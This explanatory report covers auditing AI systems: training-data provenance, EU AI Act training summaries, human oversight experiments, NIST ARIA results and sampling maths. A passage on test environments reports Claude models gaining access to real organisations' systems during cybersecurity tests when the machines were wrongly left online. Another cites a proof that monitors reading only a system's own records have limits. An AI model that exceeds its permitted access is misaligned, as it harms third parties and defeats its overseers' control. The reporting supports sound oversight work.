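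A newspaper that suspects a developer of using its archive would face this problem too. It would need similar articles that it knows the developer did not use, and its unpublished drafts may be the only ones it has. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag about 100 of 10,000 articles even if the developer had used none of them.

Wang and colleagues point to a stronger method from Hayes and others (2026), which succeeded on data from the first stage of training. It involved training many extra models for comparison, which is extremely expensive. That might be worthwhile in a major lawsuit, but hardly in a routine audit.

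Searching the training data is a much better option for an auditor who has access to it. Shi and colleagues did this to ensure that their comparison texts were new to the models. They indexed everything OLMo 2 had trained on and rejected any candidate if 20% or more of its short word sequences appeared there. A company that wants to keep its data private could run such a search on its own machines while the auditor watches. The search would show whether a text is in the files, but the auditor would still need a contract or licence to know whether the company had permission to use it.

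### Checksums and signed records

Paul and Nandy's Governance-as-Code computes checksums of the documents that a chatbot looks up, records the version of the model that indexes them, and logs enough of each request's context to reconstruct what the chatbot received. If a customer later disputes an answer, the company can find the documents the chatbot used.

None of this covers what happened before the first checksum. A stolen document has a checksum too.

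A digital signature connects a record to whoever signed it. If the CV supplier signs a statement that 5,000 applicants agreed to have their CVs used for training, the supplier cannot easily deny the statement later, and nobody can alter it unnoticed. The statement could still be false. Signatures help most when everyone who handles the data signs in turn, starting with whoever collected it.

### Proofs of training data

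A company could show an auditor a clean dataset after training its model on a different one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to detect this. The developer keeps the training data in order, the code, and copies of the model saved during training. A verifier picks a few of the intervals between saved copies, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each, and checks that the result closely matches the next copy. The verifier also tests whether each copy shows signs of recent training on the data listed for the interval before it.

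For a very large model, this takes a lot of computing power and access to data the developer may want to keep secret. A small amount of undisclosed data is also hard to detect. The method is more practical for fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data, because the auditor might be able to repeat the whole run. Even a perfect proof would establish only which files the company used, not who wrote them or what the writers agreed to.

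### Who owes which documents under the AI Act

The AI Act splits the duty to document data between the provider of a general-purpose model and the company that builds on it. The model's provider owes information to three audiences:

- the public, through a summary of the training content;
- companies that build on the model, through documentation that includes the type and provenance of the data;
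- the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, through more detailed technical documentation on request.

Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the last two, but they still owe the public summary.

A company that builds a high-risk system on the model has to document the data it controls. Article 10 requires its data governance to address where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Paul and Nandy stress that the company does not have to document every text used to train the base model, and can generally rely on the provider's documents for that.

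A company that modifies a model heavily enough to become the provider of a new one must also publish a summary of training content. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), that summary covers only the data used for the modification and names the original model. Tracing all of a model's training data may therefore require reading several summaries, and one of them may be missing.

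The template asks for much more detail about some kinds of data than others:

| Kind of data | What the provider has to disclose | What it can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, each over 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and whether it was text, images, audio or video | Who licensed it, and on what terms |
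| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Web pages the provider collected | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, and the top 10% of websites by amount of content | The other 90% of websites, and every individual page |
| Data from users | Whether it used any, and from which products | How much it used |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | How much it used |
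| Documents a system looks up while answering | Nothing, unless the model learns from them | Everything |

Smaller companies can list fewer websites. Providers report the total amount of text by picking one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so one model in it could have been trained on up to 10,000 times as much text as another.

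### How far trade secrecy limits outsiders

The European Commission left these gaps partly to protect trade secrets. It reasons that licensed data needs little disclosure because the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. This reasoning works for a publisher that signed, but a freelance journalist whose articles are in the publisher's archive may never have seen the contract.

The owner of a small blog is in a similar position. The blog probably won't be among the top 10% of websites, and the notice only recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted sites. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly but will not check whether the provider used a particular work, so owners may have to go to court to find out.

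Trade secrecy explains only part of what outsiders cannot see, because many providers have published less than the template requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed 242 questions for grading the summaries. In January 2026 they found four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

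Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. To a question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness.

These scores measure how fully and clearly a provider answered, and the graders did not check the answers against the data. Bria AI scored 87% and 95% with a summary that reports only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The summary may be accurate, but a company that falsely ticked the same boxes would have received the same scores.

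More summaries appeared once the AI Office could enforce the rules, from 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39. The lab has since raised its count to 80. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives grades for 64 of them and includes another 46 models that lack a summary the lab believes they need. Two of the three researchers behind the grading method work at the lab.

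Of the 64 graded summaries, 11 have a B+ or better for usefulness and 27 have a D+ or worse. All six from OpenAI, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, have a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Small European developers hold most of the top places. They may find it easier to be open because several of them rely on open or licensed data.

In August, the AI Accountability Lab found no provider that had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version. The version matters because a page that was open to crawlers in one version may have been closed to them by the next. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, examined C4, a popular dataset made from Common Crawl. It found that within about a year, websites had barred AI crawlers from more than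 a quarter of the content from C4's most important sources.

The European Commission says the summaries should help rightsholders assess how far a provider respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. Rightsholders can hardly assess this without the websites or the dates.

The AI Office can see more than the public. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 AI companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright law, including developers that had not published a summary. The Office has also opened a channel for complaints from companies that build on a model. The recruitment company could use it if its model supplier refused to provide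 the required documentation.

### Three tiers of data

Governance-as-Code divides the data behind a chatbot into three tiers, according to who controls it:

| Tier | Who documents it | What the software looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model's provider | A public summary that exists and is machine-readable |
| Fine-tuning data | The company that builds the chatbot | A source for each item, who wrote or labelled it, and which quality filters the company applied |
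| Documents the chatbot looks up | The company that builds the chatbot | A checksum for each version of the collection, and a log of what the chatbot received |

The division is sensible because each company has to provide only records it can be expected to have. But the check on the base model covers only records. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 would probably pass because it is a plain text file, even though it got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness.

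One of the two systems that Paul and Nandy examined was a financial advice chatbot, which passed the check because its base model had a public summary. That pass revealed little about the other tiers. A company had fine-tuned the chatbot on 42,000 pairs, each presumably a question with an expert's answer, but had no record of who had written or labelled them. Only 67% of the pairs had a recorded source. The other 33%, about 13,860 pairs, came from a contractor with no documented quality process.

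The software found these gaps in the second tier because a blank field is easy to detect. Finding them does not show whether the recorded sources for the other 28,140 pairs are correct, or whether the company had the right to use any of the pairs.

### How to trace the 42,000 pairs

An assessor could answer those questions in five steps. The figures below that go beyond the case itself are invented to show the method.

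The assessor lists every dataset in all three tiers, with its supplier, date, contract, licence, checksum and any personal data it contains. The assessor should compile this list from the training software and storage logs as well as the company's register. If the log shows that the fine-tuning run used 45,000 pairs but the register lists 42,000, the assessor has to find out where the extra 3,000 came from before doing anything else.

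The software has already counted the 13,860 pairs whose sources are missing, so the assessor does not need to sample them to find that out. From the other 28,140, the assessor picks 59 at random, because finding all 59 correct would rule out an error rate of 5% or more. Even then, about 1,400 records could still be wrong.

A random sample can also miss a small but serious problem. If one writer copied 1% of these pairs from a paid newsletter, a sample of 59 would include none of them 55% of the time (0.99^59). The assessor should therefore add a few pairs from each source and each delivery.

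For every pair in the sample, the assessor opens the recorded source, confirms that it contains the text, and finds the licence terms that applied when the company collected it. The licence has to allow both commercial use and training. If an expert based an answer on a real client's finances, the assessor also has to find out whether the client agreed.

The licence listed on a dataset's hosting site is often missing or wrong, so it is worth checking the original paper and web page. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. The auditors found many of the missing licences in the original papers and web pages, but about 30% of the datasets still had none.

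The results for the random sample might look like this:

| Result | Pairs | What the company does next |
|---|---|---|
| The source matches, and its licence allows commercial training | 52 | Nothing |
| The source matches, but its licence allows only research | 3 | Buys a suitable licence or removes everything from that source |
| The source matches, but nobody can find a licence | 2 | Asks the owner |
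| The recorded source does not contain the text | 2 | Finds out who entered the record and checks their other entries |

Seven of the 59 pairs (12%) have a problem. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 23%, or about 1,600 to 6,300 of the 28,140 pairs. That is too many to correct one at a time, so the company should look for a shared cause, such as a single website or employee.

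**The assessor also traces contracts forward to the data.** Starting with the data cannot reveal a dataset that is missing from the list, so the assessor follows each contract, invoice and delivery note to the files. If the contractor charged for 15,000 pairs and the file contains 13,860, the other 1,140 may have failed a quality check, or another team may have used them to train a model that nobody listed.

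The same method works for promises to delete data. The assessor can pick ten people who withdrew consent, or a licence that expired in June, and check whether the data is still in the files or in a newer version of the chatbot.

**Interview the suppliers.** For the 13,860 pairs without a source, the contractor may be the only place to start. Useful questions include:

- Who wrote the answers, and what qualified them to give financial advice?
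- What instructions did they have about copying from books, websites or client files?
- Did any of them use a language model, and did its terms allow this?
- What did they sign about the use of their work?
- Which deliveries did someone reject, and why?

The contractor has an interest in giving reassuring answers, so the assessor should ask for payment records and speak to several of the writers. If the contractor says that 40 experts wrote the pairs but paid only six people, the assessor should find out who wrote the rest. The company's contract should give it the right to these records and interviews. Otherwise, the contractor can refuse and call its list of writers a trade secret.

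Some pairs will probably still have no known source. The company can replace them, or keep them and record the reason and the risk. Deleting them from the file does not change the chatbot, which has already learned from them. To remove their influence reliably, the company has to fine-tune the base model again without them.

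## How to assess deployment context and human oversight

A company can have a licence for every CV in its training data and still sell its assistant for a use where nobody should rely on it. Testing the output may not reveal this, because the same output can be harmless in one use and harmful in another.

For example, a language model might summarise a CV as "four jobs in five years, with a gap in 2023".

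| Who reads the summary | What happens if it misleads them | Likely class under the AI Act | What is worth testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant improving their own CV | They rewrite a line that was fine | Not high-risk | Whether the summary is accurate |
| A recruiter deciding whom to reject | The applicant loses a chance of a job and never learns why | High-risk (employment) | Whether the summaries put carers or people who have been ill at a disadvantage, and whether recruiters open the CV |
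| A bank deciding on a loan | A reliable borrower gets no credit | High-risk (creditworthiness) | Whether job changes predict missed payments, and for which groups |

An accuracy test would give the same result in all three cases. Before choosing a test, someone has to decide what the system is for, whom it affects, how much risk those people may reasonably bear, and how the law classifies the use. The classification can depend on small details. Article 6 of the AI Act exempts some systems with a use listed in Annex III from being classified as high-risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people. Putting the dates on CVs into one format is probably a procedural task, while sorting applicants by how often they change jobs probably goes beyond one.

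*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes monitoring software in which language models score a chatbot's answers while people use it. One question is whether an answer on a sensitive health, legal or financial matter encourages the user to check it or consult a professional. Dussert does not expect this advice in a summary of a bank's annual report, because the user wants information and is not making a personal financial decision. If the user were about to put their savings into the bank's shares, the same summary would arguably need that advice.

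Reading more of the system's own records may not settle such questions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. If two situations leave identical records but the system is serving its authorised goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the records must give the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one. Adding monitors that read the same records does not help.

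Their example is a reference in a scientific paper. It looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so checking it requires a literature search. For the CV summary, the missing fact is how the reader will use it. Software can sometimes fetch outside facts, so the proof does not show that a person has to do every check. But people still have to decide which facts matter and what standard to apply.

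### Reviewing the use with the people it affects

An assessor can start by comparing an AI system's written purpose with how customers use it. Sales material, customers' settings and a sample of real requests are useful evidence. If a recruitment company describes its assistant as a tool for filling office jobs, but a tenth of the requests come from hospitals, the company has to assess that use or stop it.

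Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers, including public bodies and companies that assess creditworthiness, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harms are likely, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur. A private employer that screens CVs with AI generally does not have this duty but could use the same list.

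The article does not require deployers to consult the affected groups, and people who write an assessment alone will mostly list harms they can already imagine. The recruitment company could ask careers advisers to find a dozen rejected applicants, rather than choosing them itself, and pay the applicants for their time. Concrete material works better than general questions about AI. An applicant who sees an invented ranking that includes a CV like their own might explain that people often leave a gap unexplained because they were having cancer treatment.

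Twelve people can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure, though they cannot show how common it is. The company could then run an automated test on pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap. The assessor should record each concern, what the company decided and who decided it, and come back a few months later to see whether anything changed.

Expert review adds knowledge that both the applicants and the engineers may lack. For a recruitment assistant, an employment lawyer, an occupational psychologist and an experienced recruiter would be more useful than three specialists in language models. Each should write down an opinion before hearing the others, including what would make them reject the use altogether. If two would accept it and one would reject it, the decision-maker should read the written rejection, because an average score would hide it.

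A field trial then shows what happens in practice. The assistant can first rank applicants without showing recruiters the results, so that its mistakes harm nobody. The company then randomly chooses which vacancies use the assistant. Reviewers compare the shortlists without knowing which vacancies used it, and someone checks the rejected applicants during the trial. Two weeks is probably too short, since recruiters may check a new tool carefully at first and trust it more as they get used to it.

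### What NIST's ARIA programme found

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) compares ways of testing the same application. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do, red teaming has people attack it, and field testing has people use it as they normally would. Field testing can show what content people encounter, and NIST also expects it to show how often interactions help or harm people, and which people they affect.

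Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications planned meals, planned trips or gave information about television series without spoilers. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

The red teamers came from a public exercise that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) explains that such exercises respond to two criticisms of testing by developers: their teams are not varied enough, and general lists of risks do not fit the norms of a particular setting. The same non-profit, Humane Intelligence, later ran an exercise with Singapore's IMDA across nine countries and languages.

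NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. All the underlying ratings came from people, either expert assessors who labelled the conversations or testers who filled in questionnaires. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk that the application is invalid or unreliable.

| Source of the score | Trip planner | TV information | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
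| Fixed prompts, expert labels | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, expert labels | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers' own ratings | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, expert labels | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers' own ratings | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the three applications because each had a different task. But the scores for each application show how much the method matters. On the fixed prompts, the trip planner looked almost free of problems and the meal planner looked poor. When ordinary users talked to them, the experts gave the two fairly similar scores.

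The overall score is the highest of the three levels' averages, each of which combines the experts' and testers' ratings. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from a short script about hamburgers and hot dogs. People who used the planner to plan their own meals rated it much better, at 2.03.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations: the users may have missed problems that the experts noticed, the model may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first would be the most worrying for anyone who treats user satisfaction as evidence of safety. In the field tests, experts gave the meal planner 5.12 for out-of-date information, while users gave it 1.67 for unhelpfulness.

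The results come from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the scores have no margins of error. In 111 of 741 judgments (15%) made before calibration, assessors could not determine whether an application had broken its own rule, even though the rules were simple. The pilot recorded how likely people said they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but not whether they did.

According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA is not a certification programme, and future versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own risk tolerance. Each agency or industry will therefore still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST released a planning manual for such evaluations in September 2026, which a company could use to run a smaller one on its own system.

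### A test environment connected to the internet

A test can also give misleading results, or do harm, if the people running it are wrong about the environment it runs in. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to break into the computers of made-up companies and find a hidden piece of text. They were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that a misconfiguration had left the machines connected.

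Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the partner as Irregular and attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different failure at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

The sentence in the prompt described the setting, but it would have read the same whether or not it was true. A simple program could have caught this failure by trying to load an outside web page from each machine and cancelling the run if the page appeared. But someone would first have had to doubt the description and make one of the two companies responsible for checking it.

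The recruitment company could make a similar mistake by testing a copy of its assistant that is still connected to the live email system. The first simulated rejection would then go to a real applicant. Before a test, an assessor should list what everyone assumes about the setting, such as which data are invented and which connections are closed, and try to disprove each assumption.

### Reviewing incidents

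Anthropic's search for affected tests also shows how an incident review can miss incidents. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

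The second search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding known cases is a good check on a search, though four are too few to show that it would find every kind of incident. The first search failed because it did not cover all the relevant transcripts. An incident reviewer should find out where all the records are before searching them for problems.

For the recruitment assistant, those records would include complaints, corrected rankings, and cases where a recruiter overruled the assistant. The reviewer reconstructs what the recruiter saw, how long they had to decide, and whether they could have known that the ranking was wrong. A finding that the recruiter should have been more careful is rarely sufficient if they had to click three times to see the CV.

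A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that a recruitment assistant is working properly. Rejected applicants seldom learn how the assistant ranked them, so they cannot report a mistake. The reviewer should also examine a random sample of rejections that nobody complained about.

### An answer that recommends human review

Human oversight depends on the setting more than most requirements do, so evaluators may measure something in the model's output instead. Dussert's software checks each answer against four yes/no questions. One is whether an answer about a high-impact decision explicitly recommends that a person validate it before anyone acts. Another is whether the answer gives enough reasons and sources for someone to review it.

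Dussert tested four small language models as judges on ten oversight cases, asking the questions in three different orders. On average, the models agreed with the expected answers 59.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best averaged 66.7% and the worst 40%. Dussert wrote the expected answers alone and estimates an uncertainty of up to 30 points either way. Larger models would probably do better.

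But even a perfect judge would measure only what the answer recommends. The recruitment assistant could end every ranking with "a recruiter should review this list" while recruiters accept every list unread. It would still score better on that question than another company's assistant that never mentions review, even if that company has better oversight because two recruiters read every CV.

The score can still show whether the assistant presents its rankings as final. But Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and the wording of an answer provides no evidence about any of these.

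### Experiments on whether people catch errors

A more direct method is to give people AI output that contains known errors and count how many they correct. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

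| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference, so a company that looked only at those cases could conclude that any of these radiologists would be a suitable overseer. Experience did matter when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group gave the right classification less than half the time.

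*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the recruitment assistant. In 1,526 scenarios, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and used names and memberships to suggest each candidate's race. Some participants received recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group.

Participants with no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some people who considered them poor or unimportant, so asking recruiters whether they trust the assistant would not reliably show how much it affects them.

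A better model can also make the people overseeing it less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs each with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV and assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. This fits what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation, that automation leaves people the hardest cases while giving them less practice. Li and colleagues also discuss this irony.

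In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several interface designs for reducing overreliance on AI, with 199 participants. Designs that made people think for themselves, such as by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the suggestion did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses the interface its recruiters like best may therefore choose the one with the weakest oversight.

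These experiments took place under artificial conditions, so their percentages will not carry over to a particular company, but their method does. If the recruitment company plants faulty rankings in its recruiters' queue, it needs a safeguard that removes them before they affect an applicant. Experts should agree beforehand that each planted ranking is wrong. The company should also count how often recruiters overrule correct rankings, because a recruiter who rejected every ranking would catch every error.

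The proportion of planted errors affects the result. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If 10% of the rankings in the test are faulty but only 1% are in normal work, the test will probably overstate how well the recruiters catch faulty rankings.

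Suppose the recruiters catch 42 of 60 planted errors, or 70%. The true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 80%. If 5% of the assistant's rankings are wrong and recruiters catch 70% of those, 15 in every 1,000 rankings will still be wrong after review. The frameworks do not set an acceptable number, so the company has to decide, ideally after hearing from applicants.

### Fifty of 12,000 answers

Oversight also depends on how much of the output people review. The financial advice chatbot that Paul and Nandy examined sent 12,000 answers a day to customers without prior review, and staff checked a sample of 50, or 0.4%. Paul and Nandy report that this was far short of the sample their software calculated was needed to detect a 5% deviation in quality at 95% confidence. They do not give the required number, which depends on what "detect" means.

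Checking 59 answers would give 95% confidence of finding at least one error if 5% or more of the answers are wrong, by the same calculation as for the release approvals. The 50 that staff checked would give 92% confidence, which is only slightly lower.

If the aim is to estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points, the company needs a larger sample. Without any assumption about the true rate, the calculation uses the worst case, a rate of 50%:

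n₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2

Because there are only 12,000 answers a day, the company can reduce this slightly:

n = 384.2 ÷ (1 + 383.2 ÷ 12,000) = 372.3

The company therefore has to check 373 answers. If it already expects a rate near 5%, checking about 73 would give the same margin of error, but a result of "somewhere between 0% and 10%" might not be much help.

Other aims lead to other numbers:

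| Aim | Answers to check each day | Share of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least one error if 5% are wrong | 59 | 0.5% |
| The same, if reviewers notice only half the errors they see | 119 | 1.0% |
| Notice that the error rate has risen from 3.2% to 7.1% | About 170 | 1.4% |
| Estimate the error rate to within 5 points | 373 | 3.1% |
| Stop wrong answers before customers see them | 12,000 | 100% |

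The third row uses the rise in invented answers that Paul and Nandy measured after the company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection. It allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the rise. At 50 answers a day, staff will have checked 100 after two days, which is enough for the first aim if the company can wait that long.

A script can do any of these calculations, but a person has to choose the aim, based on how much a wrong answer could harm a customer and how quickly the company has to find out about it. A random sample can also miss rare, serious questions, such as those about bankruptcy, so the company may want to check more of those.

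Sampling answers after they have gone out helps the company measure the chatbot's accuracy but does little for individual customers. If 5% of the 12,000 daily answers are wrong, 600 customers a day get a wrong answer. Reviewers who catch every error in a sample of 373 answers will find about 19 of them. Checking all 12,000 at two minutes each would take 400 hours, or 50 people working eight-hour days, and by the afternoon those reviewers would probably be approving answers without reading them.

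Governance-as-Code assigns each action to one of three kinds of oversight. People approve irreversible actions before they run, review reversible actions with moderate risk by a deadline after they run, and check only a sample of the rest. Software can confirm that irreversible actions don't run without approval, that reviewers meet their deadlines, and that the queue is no longer than they can handle. None of the paper's seven oversight checks tests whether reviewers notice errors.

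Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible. For example, the company can correct a wrong answer about a loan the next morning, unless the customer has already signed the contract.

AI agents make the timing harder, because one mistake can affect every step that follows. Li and colleagues calculate how many steps an agent can take between checks:

steps = ln(target) ÷ ln(p), rounded down

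p is the chance that a step is right if all the earlier ones were, and the target is the lowest acceptable chance that every step since the last check is right. With p at 95%, a target of 50% allows 13 steps between checks, while a target of 90% allows two. The company can estimate p from tests, but it has to choose the target. Li and colleagues also want a check before any irreversible action, whatever the interval. For the recruitment assistant, a recruiter would look at the CV before the rejection email goes out.

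## Whether test coverage leads organisations to neglect the rest

Tracing releases, questioning suppliers and planting wrong rankings all take staff time, while an automated test takes very little once someone has set it up. A company with a good testing tool may therefore concentrate on the requirements the tool covers and neglect the others, even if nobody intends this. If the recruitment company's largest customer wants a red-teaming report every quarter and never asks who can stop a release, the company will fix leaks first.

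Supporters of automation expect organisations to give untested requirements more attention, because automation frees people for work that needs judgment. Bandara and colleagues estimate that collecting evidence by hand for a security certification typically takes more than 100 person-hours per audit cycle, much of it spent on tasks like taking screenshots of cloud consoles. They also want automatically collected evidence to replace people's statements about their own controls, since a screenshot can be out of date before an auditor sees it. Such evidence is better suited to checking cloud settings than to checking what staff know. The Governance-as-Code software saved 54 hours on one audit, but this helps with untested requirements only if staff spend some of those hours on them.

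### An economic model of measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied the same problem in schools. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on whether doing more of one kind of work makes the other kind harder or easier.

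A simplified version fits a company that divides its effort between measured work, t1, and unmeasured work, t2. Three other numbers matter:

- b is the reward for each unit of measured work, such as the sales that a good test report brings in.
- m is the company's own motivation to do a unit of unmeasured work.
- g is how strongly the two kinds of work compete, from −1 to 1. It is positive if doing more of one makes the other harder, and negative if it makes the other easier.

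The company chooses t1 and t2 to get the most from:

b·t1 + m·t2 − (t1² + t2² + 2g·t1·t2) ÷ 2

The last part is the cost of the effort. At the best choice, a little more of either kind of work costs exactly what it brings in, so b = t1 + g·t2 and m = t2 + g·t1. Solving these two equations gives:

t1 = (b − g·m) ÷ (1 − g²)

t2 = (m − g·b) ÷ (1 − g²)

With m at 1, the results are:

| How the two kinds of work interact | Reward for measured work (b) | Measured work (t1) | Unmeasured work (t2) |
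|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| They do not interact (g = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

If the two kinds of work compete, raising the reward from 1 to 1.5 halves the unmeasured work. Total effort still rises, from 1.33 to 1.67, so a manager who looked only at the total would think things had improved. If the two help each other, the same increase in reward leads to more unmeasured work.

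Within one company, testing can both take time away from the other requirements and make them easier to assess. A security engineer who has to finish an attack report by Friday has less time to ask staff whom they would tell about a leak. But a report showing that the assistant gave out three home addresses makes the next interview easier, because the assessor can ask who decided that the assistant needed access to addresses. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the cost of effort depends only on the total, so tasks always compete for effort. That assumption is realistic for a small compliance team with a fixed number of hours.

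The model also gives the best size for the reward. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth v1 to customers and a unit of unmeasured work is worth v2. If measurement is perfect, the best reward for the customers and the company together is:

b = v1 − g·v2

With g at 0.5 and v1 at 2, the best reward is 1.5 if v2 is 1, but only 1 if v2 is 2. The more the unmeasured work matters, the less customers should pay for good test results. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that in an extreme case the best reward is zero. In their example, a builder renovating a house might rush the job to earn a bonus for finishing on time. If careful work is essential and the owner cannot measure it, a fixed fee is better.

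This advice assumes that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. A company with no motivation of its own to do unmeasured work (m = 0) will do none unless the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier, and cutting the reward for good test results will not change that.

### When automation frees time

In the same model, suppose a new tool halves the time each test takes and customers reward every extra test. An hour of testing then earns twice as much, which has the same effect as raising b from 1 to 2. With g at 0.5, the company stops all unmeasured work.

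If customers want a fixed set of tests and pay nothing for more, the company can do the same testing in half the time. Measured work falls from 0.67 to 0.33, and unmeasured work rises:

t2 = m − g·t1 = 1 − 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.83

Automation frees time for judgment if the demand for testing has a limit. Red teaming has no natural limit, because a generator can always produce more prompts and a vendor can always add another plugin. A company that wants to use the saved time elsewhere has to decide in advance how much testing is enough.

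### Which tools exist for auditing AI

The studies closest to this question examine which tools exist, what employers do under an audit law, and what happened in other fields. None tracks how much work organisations do on untested requirements before and after they adopt a testing tool, which a direct measure of neglect would require.

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 AI auditing tools found between August 2022 and September 2023, and reports interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. Its definition of "tool" is broad enough to include checklists and statements of principles.

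| Stage of an audit | What the tools help auditors do | Tools | Share of 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | Find systems and harms to investigate | 43 | 11% |
| Identifying and managing standards | Set principles, checklists and documentation | 184 | 47% |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's models and data | 12 | 3% |
| Collecting data | Gather evidence about how a system behaves | 42 | 11% |
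| Analysing performance | Measure and explain accuracy, fairness and other behaviour | 116 | 30% |
| Communicating audits | Present results to a wider audience | 2 | 0.5% |
| Advocacy | Campaign for changes after an audit | 13 | 3% |

The counts add up to 412, probably because some tools serve more than one stage. A table in the same paper gives slightly higher numbers for most stages.

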